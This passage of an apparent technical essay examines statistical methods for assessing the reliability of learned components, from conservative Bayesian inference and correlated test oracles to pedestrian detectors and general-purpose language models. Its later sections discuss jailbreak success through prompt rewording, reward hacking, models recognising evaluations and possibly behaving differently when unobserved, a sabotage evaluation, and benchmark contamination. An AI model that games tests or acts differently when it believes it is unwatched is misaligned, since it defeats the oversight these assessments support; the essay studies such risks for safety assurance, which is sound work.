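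The reason is that the belief allows for vehicles that almost never kill anyone. Zhao and colleagues assume only that no vehicle can have a fatality rate below 10⁻¹⁵ per mile, since tyres and engines sometimes fail. When there have been no deaths, the good vehicles have a rate of ε in the worst case. Once someone has died, their worst-case rate falls to 10⁻¹⁵, because that is the rate at which a good vehicle is least likely to have caused the death. In the example with 43 deaths, each one reduces the odds on the claim by a factor of nearly nine million. By the same formula, a vehicle that had driven enough miles without a death to support the human-level claim (69 million) would need about 1.5 billion more after a single death.

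This also affects a learned component with a much weaker target. Take the earlier case with θ at 90%, ε at 10⁻⁴ and p at 10⁻³, and suppose that one test fails. The number of tests needed for 99% confidence now depends on the lowest pfd that the assessor considers possible:

| Lowest possible pfd | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | about 7,100 |
| 10⁻⁶ | about 9,300 |
| 10⁻⁸ | about 13,900 |

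The frequentist number is about 6,640. If the assessor allows a pfd of zero, a single failure reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero permanently.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) gives a general theory for this situation. An assessor divides the possible pfds into intervals, assigns a probability to each, and wants to know the chance that the system will handle the next m demands correctly. In the worst case, the probability in each interval is concentrated at a single point.

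After a failure, the assessor needs to divide the pfd range into at least three intervals. The worst case puts all of the lowest interval's probability at a pfd of zero, which the failure has ruled out. If only one other interval remains, it extends up to 1, so the worst case is a system that nearly always fails. Adding a middle interval prevents this but requires evidence that the system is very reliable though imperfect. This requirement suits learned components, which nobody expects to be perfect.

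Salako and Muhammad compare their result with the one from a uniform prior. The target is a 99% chance of passing the next 46 demands. Their assessor states only the uniform prior's probabilities for three intervals, divided at 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

| Failures | Total demands, uniform prior | Total demands, worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 |
| 9 | 46,239 | 245,460 |

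The worst case requires five to ten times as many demands. This ratio is weak evidence of what a good second leg could achieve, because a uniform prior gives only a one-in-10,000 chance that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴. If the upper end of the middle interval were above about 2.2 × 10⁻⁴, no number of later successes could meet the 99% target after a single failure.

They also recall Littlewood and Wright's 1997 result on repairs during testing. After a fault is fixed, it is more cautious to keep the failure and the earlier successes on record and assume that the repair changed nothing than to start a new count.

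### Does a single failure rate hide too much?

All these calculations describe the system with one overall failure probability. Popov (2025), in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, argues that this ignores the conditions in which a vehicle is driven. If a fleet drove mostly on quiet motorways, the calculation would count those miles the same as miles in city traffic.

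His alternative is a multivariate model that has a separate accident probability for each driving condition and also treats the share of each condition as uncertain. Both are updated as the vehicles drive. In an invented example, five vehicles drive 500 miles in total without an accident:

| Condition | Expected share before | Expected share after | Expected accident probability before | Expected accident probability after |
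|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 22.8% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| 2 | 10% | 22.2% | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 3 | 40% | 24.8% | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 30% | 17.7% | 0.20% | 0.19% |
| 5 | 10% | 12.5% | 0.25% | 0.21% |

After accident-free driving, the expected accident probability falls in every condition. But the vehicles drove much more than expected in condition 1, the most dangerous, so the predicted share of future driving in that condition rises. The overall expected accident probability, which weights each condition's probability by its predicted share of driving, therefore rises from 0.229% to 0.245% per mile.

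A model with a single failure rate can't show this. In Popov's example, the prior gives 2.83% confidence that the accident probability is at most 0.001. After the 500 miles, that confidence falls to 2.3% under the multivariate model, but conservative Bayesian inference with ε at 0.001 still guarantees 2.83%, so the method meant to be conservative gives the more optimistic result.

Popov also finds the method far too harsh once accidents occur. With two accidents in the 500 miles, it guarantees about one in a million for the same claim, compared with 2.2% in the multivariate model. He doubts a method with both faults is useful in practice. He also cites evidence that safety monitors in current vehicles are far from perfect, which makes a high θ harder to justify.

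Defenders of the conservative method can answer much of this by pointing out that the prediction gets worse only because Popov's model treats the test miles as a sample of future driving. If the shares had stayed at their original values, the overall accident probability would have fallen to 0.195%. Developers often have good reason to test more in dangerous conditions, but that choice is not evidence that customers will drive in them more often.

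If the test miles do reflect future driving, the assessor's original belief was about the wrong mix of conditions, which the scale factor can correct. The share of condition 1 grew by a factor of 2.28, more than any other, so a belief that the accident probability is at most 0.001 under the old mix supports only a limit of 0.00228 under the new one. The guaranteed confidence in the 0.001 limit is then zero, below the multivariate model's 2.3%.

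Some of Popov's comparisons also overstate the problem. For a claim of 0.002, he reports 54% confidence from the conservative method and 36% from the multivariate model. The 54% assumes 41% initial confidence in 0.001, but his prior gives that much confidence only in 0.002. Its confidence in 0.001 is 2.83%, which reduces the conservative result to about 4.6%. For a claim of 0.003, he reports 93%, but the corrected figure is about 7%. Both corrected figures are well below those of the multivariate model. His objection still holds for a claim at ε, where testing cannot raise the guaranteed confidence but a change in conditions can make that confidence wrong.

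The multivariate model also relies on strong assumptions. It requires a complete prior for every condition, which conservative Bayesian inference was meant to avoid, and it assumes that driving in one condition gives no information about the others. Popov accepts that the second assumption may be hard to justify, since one fault can cause accidents in several conditions. He points out that using a single failure rate goes to the opposite extreme, because it treats every mile as if it had been driven in all the conditions at once.

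Salako and Muhammad describe the method's conservatism as relative, not absolute. It finds the worst prior that fits the stated beliefs, but only within the chosen statistical model, and a model with one constant failure rate doesn't allow for a change in conditions. Popov's advice that developers record the conditions of every test is therefore sound for learned components. An assessor needs those records even to estimate S.

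*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) extends the conservative method to some changes in conditions, using the example of a vehicle that operates in the same city in different seasons. An assessor who believes that the new season is no more dangerous than the old one can reuse some of the earlier evidence and needs less new driving. This could help when a vehicle is tested in winter and then used in summer, but the belief would be much harder to defend for a change from summer to winter.

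## Do doubts about the two legs go together?

Conservative Bayesian inference can combine evidence from a second leg with test results, but one mistake, such as a misunderstood requirement, may undermine both legs. Littlewood and Wright modelled this problem for an argument about protection software that had a testing leg and a verification leg.

### A network linking testing and verification

Their model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities whose arrows show which quantities directly affect the probabilities of others. It has six nodes:

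| Node | What it represents | Depends directly on |
|---|---|---|
| Z | Whether the specification is correct | nothing |
| O | Whether the oracle is correct | Z |
| S | The pfd | Z |
| V | Whether the verification succeeds | S and Z |
| T | Whether the tests show any failures | S and O |
| C | Whether the assessor accepts the claim | V and T |

The assessor accepts the claim that the pfd is below 10⁻³ if the verification succeeds and the tests show no failures. With a correct oracle, a system with pfd s passes n tests with probability (1 − s)^n. With a faulty oracle, every test appears to succeed, whatever the system does. Verification always succeeds if the specification is wrong, and can still give the wrong result if the specification is correct, at rates the assessor chooses. Littlewood and Wright also assume that the pfd tends to be higher when the specification is wrong.

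The assessor states four probabilities for the specification and the oracle: that both are correct, that only the specification is, that only the oracle is, and that neither is. This joint prior determines how far the doubts about the two legs go together. When both legs succeed, Bayes' rule gives:

doubt = P(pfd above 10⁻³ and both legs succeed) / P(both legs succeed)

In one example, the specification has a 20% chance of being wrong, verification against a correct specification never makes a mistake, and the system passes 4,602 tests. The rows below differ only in how often the oracle is wrong when the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright give the first and last rows, and the others come from their formula.

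| Chance that the oracle is wrong if the specification is | Doubt after both legs succeed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.00022 |
| 5% | 0.0064 |
| 20% | 0.024 |
| 50% | 0.055 |
| 100% | 0.098 |

The doubt grows more than 400-fold, even though the assessor's trust in the specification is the same in every row. A 5% chance of a shared mistake already makes the doubt about 29 times larger, which removes most of the benefit of having two legs.

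In their most encouraging example, verification alone and testing alone each leave a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. That is almost two thirds lower, but still well above the 0.014 that multiplying the two doubts would give.

The paper describes the association between a correct specification and a correct oracle in this example as positive, but its printed probabilities make the association negative. The oracle is correct in 71% of cases when the specification is wrong and in only 38% when it is right. These probabilities reproduce the published 0.045, so in the example each leg is more likely to be sound when the other is not. The table below keeps the overall confidence in the specification and the oracle the same and changes only the association.

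| Association | Doubt from testing alone | Doubt from both legs |
|---|---|---|
| Negative, as printed | 0.12 | 0.045 |
| None | 0.13 | 0.069 |
| Positive, of the same size | 0.13 | 0.091 |

If doubts about the two legs are positively associated, which Littlewood and Wright consider likely in practice, the second leg removes only about a quarter of the doubt. In another of their examples, which does have a positive association, adding verification to testing reduces the doubt from 0.074 to 0.062.

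### When good news lowers confidence

A second leg can increase doubt even when it succeeds. Suppose the specification and the oracle are either both right or both wrong, with an 80% chance of being right. With the other settings from the example that ended at 0.062, testing alone leaves a doubt of 0.088, and a successful verification raises it to 0.104. A wrong specification lets every program through, while a correct one rejects many, so the success raises the probability of a wrong specification from 30% after testing to 35%, and the oracle is wrong in the same cases. Littlewood and Wright noticed this effect but thought such a strong association might be implausible.

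Failure-free tests can also lower confidence when an argument has only one leg. In one example, an assessor is 99.6% confident that the pfd is below 10⁻³ before testing, but 66.8% confident after 17,921 tests without a failure.

The assessor was almost sure that the pfd was about 4 × 10⁻⁴. That is low enough for the claim, but a system with that pfd should fail about seven times in 17,921 tests. A run with no failures has a probability of less than 1% if the specification and the oracle are both correct, but is certain if the oracle is faulty. Seeing such a run therefore raises the probability of a faulty oracle from 0.6% to 47%. In most cases where the oracle is faulty, the specification is wrong too, and the system is then very unreliable.

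A successful verification can have the same effect. In another example, it reduces confidence from 99.97% to 77%. The assessor thinks a program has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing verification against a correct specification, so a success suggests that the specification is wrong.

Two legs that each raise confidence can also give less confidence together than one of them gives alone. An assessor with 80% initial confidence reaches 96.6% after a successful verification alone and 99.96% after 10,006 clean tests alone. With both, confidence is 96.7%, so adding the verification to the tests increases the doubt almost 90-fold. Littlewood and Wright looked for the reverse case, in which adding clean tests to a successful verification lowers confidence even though each would raise it alone, and did not find one.

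They do not present these results as predictions about real assessors. Some of the beliefs needed to produce the results look unrealistic, and the effects may be artefacts of the model's pessimistic rules. They had not expected the results, and they warn against trusting the output of such a network without understanding how it arises.

The result depends heavily on how a faulty oracle is assumed to behave. If the faulty oracle in the example with 17,921 tests noticed just 1% of failures, the clean run would raise confidence to over 99.9% instead of lowering it. The unreliable system that explained the clean run would fail on about a third of all demands, so even a poor oracle would notice some of its failures. A clean run that lowers confidence is more plausible when a component rarely fails and the oracle misses those failures, as when human labellers overlook the same distant pedestrians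 as the detector.

Whether clean tests can lower confidence also depends on the claim. They can never lower confidence that the pfd is exactly zero, because a perfect system always passes. With a weaker claim, confidence can fall because clean tests count against systems that satisfy the claim but would be expected to fail occasionally, as with Salako and Zhao's correlated tests.

### Adding the test profile

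The network assumes that the test profile matches real use perfectly, which Littlewood and Wright call unrealistic. For a learned component, this may be the most doubtful assumption. A seventh node, "is the profile representative?", with an arrow to the test result, can represent this doubt in the network.

The same conservative rule then says that unrepresentative tests always succeed. This gives:

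P(no failures) = (1 − s)^n if the oracle is correct and the profile is representative

P(no failures) = 1 otherwise

The two nodes can therefore be treated as one. All of Littlewood and Wright's formulas still hold if "the oracle is correct" becomes "the oracle is correct and the profile is representative". A long record with no observed failures can then be evidence that the tests were too easy, just as it can be evidence that the oracle was missing failures.

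For example, suppose that a pedestrian detector has a pfd of either 5 × 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻², and that the labels are known to be correct. Before testing, an assessor holds these beliefs, which are only illustrative:

| | Detector is good | Detector is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Profile is representative | 90% | 5% |
| Profile is not representative | 2% | 3% |

The claim is that the pfd is below 10⁻³, so it is true only if the detector is good. The assessor's beliefs then change as follows:

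| Failure-free tests | Confidence in the claim | Probability that the profile is unrepresentative |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92% | 5% |
| 300 | 96% | 6% |
| 1,000 | 95% | 8% |
| 4,603 | 79% | 36% |
| 10,000 | 46% | 89% |

The first few hundred tests without a failure rule out the combination of a bad detector and a representative test profile. As the failure-free tests continue, even a good detector becomes a poor explanation for them, because it should fail about five times in 10,000 tests. Unrepresentative tests become the more likely explanation, and the assessor believes that a detector tested on them is more often bad than good.

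This rule is also too harsh for a mild mismatch. If the scale factor S is at most 4, a detector with a pfd of 10⁻² in deployment must have a pfd of at least 2.5 × 10⁻³ on the test profile, so it would have only about a one-in-100,000 chance of passing all 4,603 tests. A mismatch can explain a long clean record only if the tests leave out nearly all the demands on which the detector fails.

The assessor can investigate a suspiciously clean record instead of just losing confidence. Comparing the test images with recent images from deployment may reveal conditions missing from the tests, and requires no labels. Asking different people to relabel a sample may reveal a faulty oracle. Running another 10,000 tests from the same collection would reveal neither problem.

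### What the legs of a learned component share

An assessor will find it hard to estimate directly how likely it is that both legs' assumptions are false. It may be easier to list the mistakes that would undermine both legs and estimate the probability of each. Suppose each leg has an assumption doubt of 10%, half of it from shared causes and the rest independent. The chance that both sets of assumptions are false is then about 5.3%, compared with 1% if nothing were shared.

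For a learned component, the list might look like this:

| Shared cause | Effect on the testing leg | Effect on a second leg |
|---|---|---|
| One data collection | The test images omit unlit streets | A reliability model gives unlit streets no weight |
| One set of labels | A missed person counts as a correct answer | A robustness proof extends the wrong answer to similar images |
| One definition of the operating domain | Nobody tests people on electric scooters | Simulation scenarios and process audits also leave them out |
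| One simulator | Simulated pedestrians are too easy to see | A runtime monitor looks effective because it was tuned on them |
| One team | The same people choose the tests and interpret unclear cases | Their misunderstandings carry over into the second argument |

If each of these five causes independently had a 1% chance of undermining both legs, the chance that at least one did would be 4.9%. If we also assume the worst case, that the claim is false whenever this happens, the two legs could support at most about 95% confidence.

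A conventional backup avoids several of these causes. A radar brake needs no image labels, and its engineers can test it separately. But if its requirements come from the same domain definition as the detector's, both systems may fail to account for the same kind of road user.

Scientific evidence has also sometimes seemed more varied than it was. In *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, Stegenga and Menon (2017) describe mesosomes, structures that biologists reported in bacteria in the 1950s and 1960s after preserving the bacteria in several ways and viewing them with both light and electron microscopes. Most scientists now think that preparing the samples created the structures. Stegenga and Menon call a shared step like this sample preparation an inferential bottleneck.

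A conclusion can be true even when the evidence for it has a bottleneck. In 1944, Avery, MacLeod and McCarty used six types of evidence to argue that DNA was the substance that passed inherited traits between bacteria. Critics objected that all six relied on the same purified sample, which could have contained up to 5% protein without the chemical tests detecting it. The conclusion was right, but six analyses of one sample were weaker evidence than they appeared. A detector's labels can be the same kind of bottleneck, however many analyses the developers run on the labelled images.

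### Do separately trained models make the same mistakes?

Developers could try to avoid a shared set of labels by having another model label or judge the tests. This hides a failure if both models give the same wrong answer. For a yes-or-no question, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, this happens whenever both are wrong. If the component fails with probability q, the labelling model errs with probability e, and their errors have correlation φ, the probability that both are wrong is:

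qe + φ√(q(1 − q)e(1 − e))

When failures are rare, even a weak correlation between the component's failures and the labelling model's errors can make a clean test almost worthless. Suppose that the component's failure rate q is 0.1% and the labelling model's error rate e is 1%. If the errors are independent, the labelling model misses 1% of the component's failures. It misses 32% if the correlation is 0.1, and 95% if the correlation is 0.3.

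Recent measurements mostly find higher correlations than these, but they are of language models. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it, or did neither. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. *SynthAVE* (2026) used models to check product data for online shops, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from three companies.

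The last column below gives the number of independent models whose average error rate would be equally uncertain, using the same design-effect formula as for clustered tests. For the forecasts, the formula uses the published correlation.

| Source | Models | Average error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9, from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 5 open-weight models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 3.5 |
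| Hossain and colleagues | 3 leading models from different companies | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 configurations | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | 3, from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |

In Kohli's main experiment, all nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% if their errors were independent. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, but differences in item difficulty explained only a small part of the gap.

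Other studies compared models' wrong answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 60% of the time on one collection of questions and 42% on another. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

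Errors in the answer key can make models appear to fail together, but they don't seem to be the main cause of shared errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 models on estimating quantities and found that their errors had correlations of 0.64 to 0.67 on measures that limit the influence of extreme values. Removing the 5.5% of items with suspect answers changed the average shared error by only 5.3%.

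We can't assume that these correlations hold for a pedestrian detector, because the models answered difficult questions and often made mistakes, while a detector suitable for a strict pfd claim would rarely fail. The correlations also don't show how often the assumptions of two legs are false together, since they were measured on answers to individual questions. But they are a reason not to assume that models from different companies make independent errors.

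### When varied evidence confirms less

Philosophers have studied a general version of this problem. The variety-of-evidence thesis states that, other things being equal, more varied evidence supports a hypothesis more strongly. Claveau and Grenier show in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* that this is often but not always true.

In their model, a hypothesis makes some observable consequences more likely, and sources report whether those consequences hold. A source may be reliable, or it may be biased and always give the same report. Evidence can be varied because it concerns different consequences or comes from sources whose reliability is independent.

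In one example, the hypothesis has a prior probability of 50% and each source has a 75% chance of being reliable. A consequence has a 33% chance of holding if the hypothesis is true and a 1% chance if it is false. One positive report raises the probability of the hypothesis to 79%. The table shows the probability after two positive reports. Claveau and Grenier give the results for a single source, and the others follow from their formulas.

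| | Both reports concern the same consequence | The reports concern different consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Both come from one source | 79% | 67% |
| They come from independent sources | 94% | 93% |

With one source, checking a different consequence reduces the probability from 79% to 67%. Even if the hypothesis is true, each consequence is fairly unlikely, so two positive reports make the assessor suspect that the source always reports positively. The probability of this bias rises from 8% to 39% after one report and to 67% after two. A clean test record casts doubt on the oracle in much the same way.

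Claveau and Grenier prove that, in their model, sources with fully independent reliability always give more support than a single shared source. When reliability is only partly independent, a small increase in independence can reduce the support. A small increase in the independence of the consequences fails to help in about 28% of the combinations of values they considered. Some combinations are more realistic than others, so such cases may be more or less common in practice. They conclude that variety remains a useful rule of thumb.

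For a learned component, this suggests prioritising independent sources of evidence. Suppose a company tests its detector on labelled photographs, then uses the same labels to check its robustness. The second check examines a different property, but passing it adds little confidence if the labels are in doubt. A separate team that collects and labels its own photographs may add more, even if it repeats the same type of test.

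Stegenga and Menon show that two pieces of evidence can each support a hypothesis but together count against it, even when they are physically unrelated. In their example, half of the suspects in a murder come from La Jolla. A blond hair at the scene raises the probability that the murderer is from La Jolla from 50% to 60%, and so does type A blood. But only 20% of the La Jolla suspects have both traits, compared with 40% of the others, so the two clues together reduce the probability to 33%. This happens because the traits are related among the suspects, even though the laboratory methods for hair and blood have nothing in common.

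Stegenga and Menon give a condition under which two pieces of evidence together support a hypothesis more strongly than either does alone. Each piece must support the hypothesis, and neither may help to predict the other once the assessor knows whether the hypothesis is true or false. The likelihood ratios then multiply. If each of two results is three times as likely for a safe system as for an unsafe one, both together are nine times as likely. They admit that their examples in which the combined evidence fails to add support are contrived, and that researchers can seldom verify the condition. To verify it for a detector, an assessor would need to know how often unsafe detectors pass both legs, and few developers have enough known unsafe detectors to find out.

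### Making the legs fail differently

The most direct remedy is to collect separate data. An independent tester could choose different streets and seasons, hire different labellers and write a separate list of hazards. This can help more than a longer test, as in the earlier calculation for testing and a proof.

Separate teams help most if they also have separate evidence. There are some signs that people's errors are less correlated than models' errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* cites typical error correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and measured 0.77 among models. Kohli's effective numbers were 4.0 to 5.8 for human annotators and 2.2 to 2.5 for the models. Still, people trained with the same labelling instructions may misread the same images, and the physicists Bloomfield and Littlewood mention were overconfident as a group.

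The evidence on using different models as judges is mixed. *SynthAVE* found an error correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Hossain and colleagues found no such drop in one of their datasets, and their leading models were about as correlated across companies as within one. Adding five weaker open-weight models to six leading ones helped more, raising the effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, greater independence does not guarantee better answers. The larger group's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, while three leading models alone reached 93.3%.

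Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared errors on a small set of trusted examples. This works when mistakes are common, but a detector with a pfd of 10⁻³ would fail only about ten times on 10,000 trusted images, which is too few to show reliably which of those failures another model would share.

Developers can also choose legs with opposite weaknesses. Bloomfield and Littlewood compare this with protection systems in which one channel monitors temperature and another monitors pressure. The designers have to know enough about the plant to judge whether each measurement would reveal problems that the other misses. For a pedestrian detector, lidar, which measures distances with its own laser light, could help find people whom labellers miss in dark camera images. It would help less in fog, which affects both lidar and cameras.

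The same approach can guide the choice of assumptions. If the testing leg depends on the right mix of conditions, the second leg should hold for any mix, as a bound for each condition does. If the testing leg depends on human labels, the second leg should use another way of deciding what is correct.

Nobody seems to have measured how much any of this reduces shared doubt in real safety arguments. Measuring it directly would require many completed arguments whose assumptions later proved true or false, and investigators may never discover an argument's false assumptions if the system doesn't cause an accident.

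A developer could roughly estimate how often those working on the second leg would miss a mistake in the test set by planting some. For example, someone outside the team could remove all the night images from a copy of the test set, or delete the labels of people in wheelchairs, and see whether they notice. If they missed five of 20 planted mistakes, the estimated chance of missing another would be 25%, with a 95% upper bound of about 46%. These figures would apply only to mistakes like the planted ones, so they would not cover kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

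## Does the approach extend to general-purpose AI models?

A pedestrian detector performs one task, so two teams can at least list the mistakes their arguments might share. A general-purpose model, such as the language model behind a chatbot, answers whatever people ask it, and some of those people want it to fail. The earlier formulas can't apply until somebody defines what counts as a demand.

### What is a demand on a chatbot or an agent?

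In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI treat one user message in a real conversation, together with everything before it, as the unit of testing. They draw messages at random from the logs of an earlier model, delete what followed, and have the new model write the next reply. The logs supply the demands for testing, as a list of plant events does for a reactor. A language model checks the replies for 20 types of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about the use of tools. The share of replies that show one type is an estimate of the probability of failure on demand (pfd) for that type.

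Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same message can produce a failure one time and a good answer the next. The pfd averages over these random choices as well as over the messages, and the formulas still hold.

OpenAI could check the forecasts by running the same grader on real traffic after each release. Among types of disallowed content whose rate changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of 13 changes, compared with seven for deliberately difficult prompts. The predicted rates were less reliable. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a type of reward hacking, in which a model does what earned reward in training instead of what its developers wanted. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. An assessor who used that forecast to claim a rate below 10⁻⁴ (10 per 100,000)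 would have been wrong.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. The biggest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as tools that behaved differently. With a perfectly realistic test environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. This is encouraging for the profile, since a factor of 2.5 raises the number of failure-free tests needed to support a claim of 10⁻³ only from 4,603 to about 11,500. But this result is from one release, and a new feature or a new group of customers could change the traffic more.

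The oracle is a weaker point because a GPT-5 model graded both the simulated and the real replies, which came from models in its own series. If it misses some type of failure, both measured failure rates will be too low and the forecast will still look accurate. The sample also leaves out business customers, software that calls the model directly, and conversations with attached files, so the results don't support claims about any of these.

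For an agent that acts over many steps using tools such as a browser, it is better to treat a whole task as the demand than a single step. If each task takes 200 steps, keeping the probability of failure per task below 10⁻³ requires a failure probability per step of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, and showing that takes about 921,000 failure-free steps. Testing 4,603 whole tasks involves about the same number of steps but does not require the steps within a task to be independent. They rarely are, because each action changes what the agent sees next. For the same reason, a new version of the agent will meet situations that the old version's logs do not contain.

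### When users search for the inputs that fail

A probability of failure on demand (pfd) is defined only for a given distribution of demands. Pipe leaks occur whether or not the protection software can handle them, but a user who wants help with a cyberattack can keep changing the request until the model complies.

Levy and Perl cite a finding that leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests at rates of 5–20% after minor changes to a prompt. If each rewording of a refused request had an independent 5% chance of working, a user would have a better than even chance of succeeding within 14 attempts. If the chance were 0.1%, the probability of failure on demand required of Sizewell B's primary protection system, the user would need about 700 attempts, which a program could make quickly.

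A user who succeeds can also publish the prompt. A prompt that never appeared in the tests might then make up 1% of traffic, which alone could raise the pfd to 1%, however many tests the model had passed.

An assessor could instead treat a whole attack as one demand. If 459 independent attacks by hired testers all failed, the 99% upper confidence bound on the success rate of such attacks would be 1%. The bound would apply only to attackers with the testers' skills, budget and knowledge. Once somebody published a better technique, every later attacker could use it, and the old results would be little help in estimating their success rate.

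Ordinary use and deliberate misuse therefore need separate claims. "Fewer than one reply in 10,000 deceives the user" is a claim about an average, so logged traffic is relevant to it. "This model cannot help anyone carry out a serious cyberattack" is a claim about the worst case, where one success may be enough. Developers can support the second claim with an inability argument, which is meant to show that the model lacks the necessary skill. If the model does lack it, the choice of prompt doesn't matter, much as a sound proof covers every demand on a protection system. But the tests must bring out the model's best performance, because a poor result may reflect poor testing rather than a lack of skill.

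OpenAI makes a similar division: it considers traditional evaluations better for rare, severe risks, and simulated deployment better for problems above a certain frequency in current traffic. For new types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, that frequency was about 0.003%. At that rate, by the failure-free formula, a 95% chance of sampling at least one case requires about 100,000 replies.

### Models that can tell a test from deployment

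Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. A model with fixed parameters can respond only to its input, so it must recognise a test from clues in the conversation, such as a tool that seems too convenient to be real. The material around a request differs between the test and deployment, even if the request itself is the same.

This is a particularly bad mismatch between the test profile and the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo's worst case assumes that all failures fall in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of deployment. That assumption is usually pessimistic, but a model that misbehaved only when it detected no signs of a test would match it exactly.

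In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked them which were which. The AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen evaluation as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. Within each of the three commercial families, the newest model scored highest.

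The scale factor S gives a rough idea of how much this could weaken the test evidence. If the models' ratings follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.89 means that a model can correctly identify about 81% of tests and 81% of deployment demands. It would then believe that 19% of tests and 81% of deployment demands were real, so S would be about 4.2. If it misbehaved only when it believed the situation was real, 4,603 clean tests would count as about 1,100. This calculation is not from the paper.

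The real effect could be smaller, because Li and colleagues asked the models directly. They regard their scores as an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, if the models answered honestly, which they did not test. Which model wrote a real-use transcript also explained 11% of the variation in the ratings, so the judges were partly responding to writing style.

Smaller models with published parameters do worse. Nayan, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested 37 of them in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* and found a best AUROC of 0.714, against 0.819 for humans. On prompts that separated the format of a benchmark from the purpose of the request, the best score fell to 0.622. One model's score dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, which suggests that it had mostly been recognising the format.

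Recognising a test matters only if it changes what the model does. Nayan and colleagues gave one model 2,587 pairs of matching requests, framed as either real or hypothetical. It flatly refused 16.5% of the real ones and 10.7% of the hypothetical ones, though the difference went almost entirely into ambiguous answers. They also gave 35 models harmful requests in several framings:

| Framing of the harmful request | Average compliance |
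|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% |
| "A grader will assess your response" | 13.2% |

These averages don't clearly support their conclusion that benchmarks make models look safer than they are, because models complied least when told that the situation was real. Telling a model this may itself make the prompt look like a test. The results do show that framing alone can change a failure rate by several percentage points, which is dozens of times a claimed pfd of 10⁻³.

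A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. In every model, the probe separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts with an AUROC above 0.7.

Better tests can give models fewer clues that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI company, and found no sabotage (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*). To make the simulation realistic, the researchers copied the tools and message patterns of a real coding assistant. When shown one real and one simulated session of ordinary coding tasks, the model best at telling them apart picked out the simulated one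 only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The sabotage scenarios were easier to recognise as tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it, and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% and 17.1%. Souly and colleagues note that some of this suspicion may come from the task itself. If a real request to retrain an AI model would make the assistant equally suspicious, the test still represents that request. Only suspicion that arises from an unrealistic environment makes the profiles differ. They also warn that their tests could miss a model that sabotages research only when it is very confident of escaping detection.

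Simulated deployment has an advantage here because its prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues found that models showed signs of recognising a test about as often in the simulation as in production, and far less often than in traditional evaluations.

### SWE-bench Verified: a leaked test with a faulty oracle

Earlier examples treated leaked test items and wrong labels separately, but the two occurred together in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming problems taken from public software projects. A model receives a problem description and has to change the code, and hidden tests, which are the oracle, check whether the change works.

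OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that one of OpenAI's models had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features missing from the problem description.

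That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark. If all of them were impossible to solve from the description, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%.

A model that has seen the answers can still pass these flawed tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description left out, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got models from three companies to reproduce parts of problems or their official solutions.

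The two faults bias the measured failure rate in opposite directions, but they may not cancel out. The audit also looked only at problems that a model often failed. For a safety claim, tests that accept wrong code are the more dangerous error, and finding them would require reviewing the problems that models passed.

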